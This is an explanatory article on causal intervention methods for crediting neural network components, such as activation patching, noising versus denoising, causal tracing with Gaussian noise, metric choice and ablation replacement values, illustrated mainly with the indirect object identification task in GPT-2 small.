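# Causal intervention methods for crediting the internal components of neural networks

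## Neural networks as causal graphs, and what credit means

Causal intervention methods are experiments on the inside of a trained neural network. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the output of one internal part, lets the remaining steps run as usual, and compares the result with that of the unmodified network. The larger the change, the more credit the part gets for the behaviour. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this field with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. Engineers choose the training procedure, but that procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Nobody writes down which part does what, so researchers use interventions to find out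 after training.

### How a network computes

A neural network transforms numbers in a fixed series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are called activations, and a neuron is the unit that produces one activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a component as anything in the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. This includes single neurons and whole layers, and the researcher chooses the size. The methods described here require only that the component's output can be read and overwritten.

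Convolutional networks are a common design for images, and their usual component is a filter. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and measures how strongly one pattern is present at each position. Early visualisations of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, showed edge detectors in the first layers and filters for more complex patterns in later layers.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, needs more explaining. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token and its place in the text. Every layer adds to this list twice. First come the attention heads. In a model that predicts the next word, each head gathers information from the current and earlier positions, weighted by how well the positions match, and adds the result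 to the stream. Then comes the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step, the stream at the end is a plain sum:

final stream = starting code + (attention + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention + MLP output of the last layer)

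Crediting each component with only its own term in the sum leaves out its effect on later terms. A head in layer 3, for example, may matter mostly through what it changes in later layers.

### A running example

Many researchers in this field test their methods on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. The network receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the station, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

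Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability was 49%, since other continuations take up the rest. The logit difference therefore compares the two names regardless of how likely the model is to predict a name at all.

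An intervention also needs a point of comparison. Wang and colleagues built matching sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. The model's run on the original sentence is called the clean run, and its run on the altered sentence is called the corrupted run. Using these pairs, they traced the behaviour to 26 heads that form a circuit, meaning a connected subset of components.

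*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the IOI task because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways. It reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, presumably because it requires more for a correct answer than the right name outscoring one other name. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so IOI is best thought of as a way to test methods.

### The computation as a causal graph

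Drawing each component of a neural network as a node, with an arrow to every component that takes in its output, gives a causal graph in the strict sense. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) explains how a network corresponds to a structural causal model, the standard formal tool for reasoning about causes. In such a model, some variables are set from outside, and each of the others is a fixed function of its parents. In a network, the input is set from outside, and the activations and output follow from it.

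*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives about the simplest useful example of a network as a causal graph: H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2), where X is the input, H1 and H2 are hidden activations and Y is the output. Intervening on H2 means replacing f2 with a constant. H2 then no longer depends on X or H1, but Y is still computed from H2 by f3. Once the input and the intervention are fixed, every value in the network is determined.

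Researchers can run the same sentence through a network again with one thing changed. Researchers in other fields can rarely do the equivalent. A doctor, for example, cannot observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. McGrath and colleagues write that a network's causal model is known "with complete certainty", down to the individual parameter.

A network's causal graph is of limited help on its own, because it is enormous and its parameters carry no labels. Asking whether one node affects another also helps little. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture. It is more useful to ask how much a component matters. The answer depends on the inputs, the value that replaced the activation, and the measure of output, so a claim of credit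 is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

### Reading an activation and overwriting it

Observing a network takes less work than intervening on it. Researchers can do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a component's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network's output may not depend on it.

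Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the point with a toy network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden nodes hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output gives the middle node weight 1 and the other two weight 0. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the nodes hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first node recovers i + j perfectly, but overwriting that node with 100 leaves the output at 6, while overwriting the middle node with 100 changes the output to 100.

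The same gap appears in trained networks. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied BERT, an early transformer, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The answer depends on how the two words are related (pugs are dogs, but not all dogs are pugs) and on whether the sentence contains "not". Probes recovered the word relation with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 places examined, so the probing results leave 34 candidates for where the relation affects the model's answer.

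So they took the activation at one place in the run on one example and put it into the run on another. They named this swap an interchange intervention, and others call it activation patching. If later layers depend on the word relation at that place, the answer should flip exactly when the two examples differ in that relation. They ran about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples, and found four subsets, the largest with 98 examples, in which the outputs matched the prediction. If the swaps had random effects, subsets of that size would almost never appear. But the dataset has 2,678 examples, so the result shows only that BERT's answers depend on this activation in the predicted way for some inputs. The 2021 paper turned the idea into a general method, called causal abstraction, for comparing a network with a hypothesised algorithm.

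### Total, direct and indirect effects

Overwriting shows that a component has an effect. Describing the route the effect takes requires some terms, most of which come from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causality. Suppose a graph has three nodes, and X affects Y both directly and through Z. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl compares a reference value of X with a new one and defines three quantities.

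- The total effect is the change in Y when X changes and everything else follows.
- The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X changes but Z keeps the value it had under the old X.
- The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays put but Z takes the value it would have had under the new X.

(The direct effect is older than the name. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined it in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl renamed it.)

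Let Z = 2X, and let X go from 0 to 1. The table works out Y under two different rules.

| Setting | X | Z | Y = 3X + Z | Y = 3X + Z + XZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the first rule, the direct effect of 3 and the indirect effect of 2 add up to the total effect of 5. Under the second, the direct and indirect effects are the same, but the total is 7. The extra 2 belongs to neither route because it arises only when X and Z change together. Pearl proves that the effects add up in linear models. In general, the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change takes X from 1 back to 0 while Z stays at 2, which moves Y from 7 to 2. That is a direct effect of −5, so the total is 2 − (−5) = 7.

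The direct and indirect effects can account for none of the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the total effect is full recovery. Neural networks are non-linear, so the credit assigned to their components is not guaranteed to sum to the behaviour.

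In work on neural networks, the terms "total", "direct" and "indirect effect" have two uses. Sometimes X is the input and Z is a component, and the indirect effect measures how much of the input's influence passes through that component. Sometimes X is the component itself and Z stands for all the components after it. McGrath and colleagues use the terms this second way, so the total effect of overwriting a head includes every later consequence, while the direct effect includes only what reaches the output without passing through later components. If we keep the input fixed, give one head the activation it would have had on another input, and let the later components respond, the change in output is both the indirect effect of the input through that head and the total effect of the head. In the IOI sentence, a head that acts at the second "John" has no direct effect on the prediction, because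 the prediction comes from the residual stream at the last position and only a later attention head can carry information there.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models, using gender bias as the test case. After "The nurse said that", their example model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio becomes 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set a chosen neuron to the activation it has when the sentence contains "man".

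They did the same with attention heads, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads together matched the effect of intervening on all 144. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks because many of the other heads reduced the effect. Ten heads can therefore match the overall figure without being the only ones that matter. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total, which surprised the researchers because the model is non-linear. This result applies to this behaviour in these models, and the aspirin case shows why nobody should assume it elsewhere.

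### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring the behaviour about. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) ties each notion to a direction of patching. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test what the network needs to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test what is enough to restore it.

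Noising and denoising can pick out different components. For example, suppose a small circuit recognises the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head in one layer passes on "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Noising finds both word inputs, as well as the head and the neuron, because breaking any of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head by itself still leaves "Peace" missing.

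Redundancy produces the opposite mismatch. If two heads each supply the right name, restoring either one is enough, but removing only one does no harm. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that neither the effect of patching a component nor the effect of deleting it bounds the other. The patching effect depends on how much the component's values differ between the two inputs, while the deletion effect depends on its value on the current input. A component with the same large value on both inputs therefore has no effect when patched, but may still be indispensable.

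*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common inference from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism", because patching other components might have changed it just as much. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a partial remedy.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker and a stronger sense, and papers do not always say which they mean. In the stronger sense, which Barez and colleagues use, the behaviour occurs when only the component in question is active. A denoising experiment tests the weaker sense, because the rest of the network still runs on the corrupted input and may contribute much to the behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a network trained on protein sequences, also ran the stronger test by setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero and checking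 whether the behaviour survived.

### What access the methods need

A method is model-agnostic, in Cirillo and colleagues' sense, if it assumes no particular architecture. Neurons and layers exist in nearly every architecture. Attention heads are the main exception, according to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), but a method that scores heads can usually score filters instead. The protein study used the same patching and ablation experiments as work on language, and Cirillo and colleagues patched a network that classifies sounds. Both networks are transformers, so the two studies show a range of subject matter more than a range of architectures. Earlier, around 2018, researchers forced neurons on and off in generative adversarial networks, which produce images.

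The methods require access to the network's internals. Patching, ablation and tracing single connections require only reading and writing activations, but they take a separate run of the network for each component tested. Scoring randomly chosen sets of components requires the same access. Attribution patching also requires gradients, the rates at which the output measure changes as each activation changes, but it estimates the effects of all components from two forward runs and one backward pass. Methods that learn a mask, a set of weights that determine which components to keep, generally require gradients too, because they train the mask by gradient descent.

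None of these methods works through a text-only interface. Someone with only a chat window could still estimate a total effect by replacing "nurse" with "man" and counting the pronouns over many replies. Estimating the indirect effect requires a run in which the sentence contains "nurse" but one component has the activation it would have for "man", which no prompt can reliably produce.

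## Activation patching: swapping one activation between two runs

In activation patching, the network processes one sentence while a single component holds the activation it had on another, which no prompt can achieve. The operation takes a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which two inputs to pair, which run to patch into, and how to measure the output, because each choice can change which components get the credit.

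### The procedure

Suppose we want to know how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* breaks the experiment into steps:

1. Choose a second input that differs in one respect and leads to a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
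2. Run the network on one input and store its activations.
3. Run it on the other input, but overwrite one chosen activation with the stored value.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Compare the output with that of the same run without the patch.
6. Repeat for every component of interest.

The pairing matters because an activation encodes many facts at once, for example that the text is in English and that it concerns a location. Both inputs share those facts, so the swap changes only what differs between the Colosseum and the Louvre.

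Each component needs its own patched run, so researchers often start by patching the residual stream at each layer and position, then move to heads or neurons once they know roughly where to look. Some results of this coarse sweep are true of any transformer. For example, overwriting the residual stream at the last position after the last layer always restores the clean answer completely, because the prediction depends on nothing else.

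### Turning the result into a score

Let M be the output measure, such as the logit difference. When clean activations go into the corrupted run, the usual score is

score = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the result, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. When corrupted activations go into the clean run, the matching score is how far the patch moves the result from clean toward corrupted, as a share of the gap between them, (M_clean − M_patched) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

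The clean input is the IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the station, John gave a drink to". The corrupted input changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The measure remains the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in every run. The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Mary | John | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
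| Corrupted | 13 | 17 | −4 | 0 |
| Corrupted, clean head A | 14 | 16 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Corrupted, clean head B | 12.5 | 17.5 | −5 | −0.125 |
| Corrupted, clean head C | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

Patching head A closes 2 of the 8 points between the two runs, though the model would still answer "John". Head B has a negative score because its clean output pushes against the right name. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in a real network, GPT-2 small, and suggested that they may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Head C may have done nothing useful, even though it appears to be the most important of the three. The discussion of metrics below explains how this can happen.

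The score can also go above 1, and it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted results are close together, because the denominator is then near zero. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how language models judge sources, caps its scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles to limit the effect of extreme values. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) instead discards examples in which the two results are too close.

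### Noising and denoising

Noising patches corrupted values into the clean run, and denoising patches clean values into the corrupted run. The two methods are not symmetric, as two small circuits show. In each circuit, components A and B feed a third component, C. In an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one input is 1. In an AND gate, C is 1 only if both are. A and B are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted input.

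| Patch to A alone | Change in OR gate | Change in AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noising (A goes from 1 to 0, B stays at 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising (A goes from 0 to 1, B stays at 0) | 1 | 0 |

Noising therefore gives A no credit in the OR gate, where B alone can produce the output, and full credit in the AND gate. Denoising does the opposite. The same holds for B, so a researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction can miss both inputs of a gate.

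Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which C is A + B. Patching either input then changes C by 1 in both directions. This suggests that, in a real network, a connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both is additive. They sorted the connections of GPT-2 small this way on the IOI task, then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the damage. Removing two did about as much harm as removing one in the AND group, and much more in the additive group. In the OR group, removing one did little. OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, while AND gates tended to join heads with different jobs.

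That is decent support for the idea, though activations in a trained network are rarely just on or off. The sorting also works properly only if the two directions yield about the same number of connections, since otherwise additive connections end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits use noising, so incomplete recovery of OR gates is a common fault. (Networks also contain backup heads, which become active only after damage and behave somewhat like OR gates.)

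Denoising restores an activation that the network computed from clean values in all the earlier layers, so the patch includes their contribution. A late component can score close to 1 while the earlier components that feed into it score almost nothing when restored alone. Denoising thus tends to find a cut across the circuit, a set of places through which all the relevant information passes, whereas noising tests every link that the behaviour needs.

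Denoising and noising can highlight quite different layers of the same model. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the residual stream scores highest in layers 17 to 22 under denoising, while the largest losses under noising occur in layers 26 to 35. These results are gradient-based estimates of patching effects, so actual patching might give somewhat different ones.

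### The corrupted input defines the question

A patch can reveal only components that respond differently to the two inputs. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence shows where the model represents the language, and pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" shows what determines which attribute the model retrieves. Heimersheim and Nanda also give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that recognises political leaders in general would get no credit from this pair, however much the answer depends on that component.

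Wang and colleagues sorted the heads in their circuit for the IOI task by function. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the last position, where it turns attention away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched clean activations into corrupted runs of this task under two different corruptions and measured the effect by logit difference. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, they found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. Their explanation is that the first corruption traces which name,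 or which position, holds the answer, while the second traces where the model processes the names themselves. Both lists are correct but incomplete, so a paper that used only one corruption and called the result "the components responsible for IOI" would have left out a major part of the mechanism.

How the task should be described also depends on the pair of prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corrupted sentence contains a randomly chosen name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one rather than producing the right name. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) deliberately uses this dependence in multiple-choice questions. One kind of corrupted prompt changes the letter of the correct option and another changes its content, so the experiments can separate choosing an answer from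 finding its label.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend narrow changes to the prompt while exploring, because these make it clearer what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of corrupted prompts that together vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. A circuit that keeps working when only the names change may still depend on something that was never varied.

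### Choosing a metric

The logit difference is the usual metric for tasks with two competing one-token answers. A head that raises both answers' logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so it gets no credit for choosing between them. The metric is also close to linear in the component outputs, because the logits come from a sum of those outputs, apart from the rescaling step. A head that adds 1 to the difference in one run will therefore often add about 1 in another.

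Head C in the invented example illustrates the weakness of the logit difference. Suppose that head C's patch wrecks the model, so that every token in the vocabulary has the same logit. The difference between "Mary" and "John" is then 0, which is halfway from −4 to 4, so the patch scores 0.5 even though it restored nothing and only destroyed the corrupted run's preference for "John". Looking at the two logits separately exposes the problem. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if–then rules in a prompt, guards against it by counting a patch as flipping the answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. Corrupting with three unrelated names also helps, because the corrupted run then favors neither "Mary" nor "John", and a wrecked model scores about 0.

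Probability avoids that false positive but is far from linear in the logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If the token started at 0.2%, its probability rises to 1.5%, and if it started at 27%, it rises to 73%. The same contribution from a head can therefore appear trivial or decisive depending on the rest of the run.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero), one of the two known negative heads, lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it using probability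 but detected it using logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with three random names, the probability started at 0.0005 and they detected neither negative head.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the patched run's whole output distribution with the clean run's. It adds up P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P_patched(t)) over every token t, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is useful when no particular pair of answers stands out, or when a researcher wants to penalise any departure from the clean run, whether it helps or hurts the right answer. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the task. In the following invented case, two noising patches change the model's next-word probabilities.

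| Run | Mary | John | the | them | KL from clean | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Patch 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 3.9 |
| Patch 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.7 |

Patch 2 nearly removes the preference for "Mary" over "John", while patch 1 leaves it unchanged. Yet patch 1 ranks as more important by KL divergence. Rounding can also make the KL divergence infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this for Pythia-160M, a small language model, where the computer rounded tiny probabilities down to zero.

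Some tasks have more than one correct token. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 45 is correct. For such tasks, *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the total probability of the correct years minus that of the others. Accuracy is a poor metric for exploratory work. Head A in the first example closes a quarter of the gap, but it would score zero on accuracy because "John" still has the higher logit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done, and giving the most weight to the logit difference when they disagree.

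### Causal tracing

Much of the interest in patching language models comes from an experiment that used the same sentence in both runs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They called their method causal tracing, a name that some later papers use for denoising in general.

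They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, the lists of numbers that represent "Space Needle" at the input. The noise had three times the standard deviation of token embeddings, and they drew it ten times for each prompt. Finally, they repeated the noisy run for every combination of token and layer, each time restoring the residual stream at that token and layer to its value from the first run.

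Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, which Meng and colleagues report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points on average, with the peak at layer 15. This early site was the new finding. Restoring states near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, was also effective, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. At the early site, MLP layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

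The last two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, however. Single MLP or attention outputs had generally negligible effects. The averages also conceal exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the first word carried most of the effect. More recently, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt put it. Three prompts are not much evidence, but they do suggest that an average peak says little about where to find an individual fact. (Whether the location is any use for editing facts is a separate dispute.)

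The amount of noise also matters. Reducing it from three standard deviations to one almost eliminated the total effect, leaving little for any restored state to recover. Meng and colleagues found broadly similar patterns with other noise distributions and in other models, including one with 20 billion parameters. But all of these tests corrupted the subject with random noise, so they could not show what would happen if a real alternative subject replaced it.

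### Gaussian noise and token replacement compared

Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal length and different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They compared corrupting a prompt with Gaussian noise to replacing its subject with the subject of the other prompt. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable under token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise.

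The metric made a difference as well. They added up the effects at the last subject token and divided by those at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under Gaussian noise, the last subject token is more important than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less important when measured by logit difference. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise and probability. Restoring several layers together sharpened their result further. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Patching a whole window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. Either way, it is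 a mistake to credit the effect to the middle layer rather than to the whole window.

Noise does not always exaggerate effects. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and on multiplication the two nearly agreed. On IOI, the two methods differed only modestly when the metric was the logit difference. Both found the same five helpful heads and the same two harmful ones, and noise also found one more head that is in the circuit. They differed more on the greater-than task when the metric was probability. Replacement found three helpful heads, all of which earlier work had also found. Noise found seven, only two of which replacement also found.

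Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so that parts of the mechanism stop working properly instead of just receiving different information. In clean IOI sentences, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After token replacement, their attention followed the same pattern with the two names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 under replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. Head 0.10, which normally helps, appeared to be harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a single task in a small model. But it fits their explanation well, and it explains how noise could give misleading results that averaging over more noise samples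 would not fix.

They recommend replacing tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists, using noise otherwise, and measuring the effect with the logit difference. They also advise patching single layers before trying windows of several layers. They tested only denoising, in language models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### What later work adopted

Benchmarks and individual studies have largely followed this advice. *MIB* supplies a fixed corrupted input for every example, so that different methods are tested on the same comparison, and uses the logit difference to judge circuits, citing Zhang and Nanda's results. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describe a competition that used the same pairs. Among the individual studies, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the normalised score to every layer and position in models that count letters, and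 *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the logit difference for one-token answers and a difference in probabilities for other tasks.

Gaussian noise is still used, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that it had seen little recent use. *Trust, but Don't Verify* uses it with three standard deviations and ten draws, as Meng and colleagues did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies noise of the same strength to models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one, and finds an early and a late site in all four models tested. This agreement with the original experiment is good evidence that the pattern extends to another kind of model, but rather weaker evidence that it would hold under a different method, since both the noise and the probability metric are the same.

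*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports a more reassuring direct comparison on images, using three models that take both images and text and judge whether a scene is safe. Its main experiments pair a safe image with an unsafe one that differs only in one edited region. Replacing the safe image with Gaussian noise gave a weaker contrast, but in the runs where noise changed the verdict, the results agreed with those from the image pairs. A supplementary test on the original image pairs pointed to the same layers. Before those layers, patching the edited region recovered on average 0.50, 0.36 and 0.35 of the verdict in the three models, while patching random regions of the same size recovered almost nothing.

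## What to put in place of an activation

Besides using an activation from a second run of the network, a researcher can overwrite a component's activation with zeros, an average, or a constant found by training. This is called ablation, and it measures how much the network depends on the component. The choice of value can change the score by a large factor, even for the same component and task.

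### Five replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) puts the common choices into one notation. Let A(x) be the component's activation on input x, M(x) the network's normal output, and M(x, a) its output when the component's activation is set to a. The component's score is E[L(M(x, a), M(x))], where L measures how far the output moves from normal, usually by KL divergence, and E is the average over the task's inputs.

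| Method | Replacement for A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[A(x)], the average over the task's inputs |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an input matched to x |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))] |

Counterfactual ablation is the same operation as noising. Names vary, however, and Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for noising with a matched prompt. There are also mixtures. Wang and colleagues replaced activations in the IOI task with their average over sentences containing three unrelated names. (Causal scrubbing, a test of a whole hypothesis about a network, relies on resampling.)

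Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each token position, but they pooled the late positions because only a few of their prompts were long enough to reach the last ones. An average over one prompt is that prompt's own activation, which reveals the input that the ablation should hide.

In a small invented example, a component's activation *a* is 1, 2, 4 or 5 on four equally common inputs, and the rest of the network computes (*a* − 3)², so the normal outputs are 4, 1, 1 and 4. The loss is the squared difference between the output after ablation and the normal output. For counterfactual ablation, the inputs that give 1 and 2 form one pair, and the inputs that give 4 and 5 form the other.

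| Method | Replacement | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | 44.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Resample | 1, 2, 4 or 5 at random | 4 or 1 | 4.5 |
| Counterfactual | the paired input's value | 1 in place of 4, or 4 in place of 1 | 9 |
| Optimal | about 4.58 (or 1.42) | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The highest score is almost 20 times the lowest. Zero and mean ablation produce outputs of 9 and 0, which no input normally gives. The counterfactual score depends entirely on how we pair the inputs. If we pair 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 instead, the score falls to 0, because the two inputs in each pair have the same output.

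### Deleting information and inserting it

Any of these replacements deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to study. But the new value can also insert information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The value may fit some other input, so that later layers process the actual input as if it were that one. Or it may conflict with the activations of other components, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training, to which they may respond erratically.

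Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs and two labels and relies on a single component to tell the inputs apart. If we delete the component's information, the best remaining answer is 50% for each label, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite, even though the component carried one bit of information in both cases.

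Spoofing makes components look more important than they are. Li and Janson scored all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the optimal ablation score was 33.0% of the mean ablation score, 17.7% of the resampling score and 11.1% of the zero ablation score. All four methods remove everything the component carries about the input, so any excess over the optimal score comes from what the replacement inserts. Under zero ablation, that excess makes up about 89% of the median component's score.

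The choice of replacement also changes how components rank. The ranking from counterfactual ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and 0.907 with the one from optimal ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which used the same model and task, ranking heads by their individual effects identified backup heads with a score of 0.603 under zero ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

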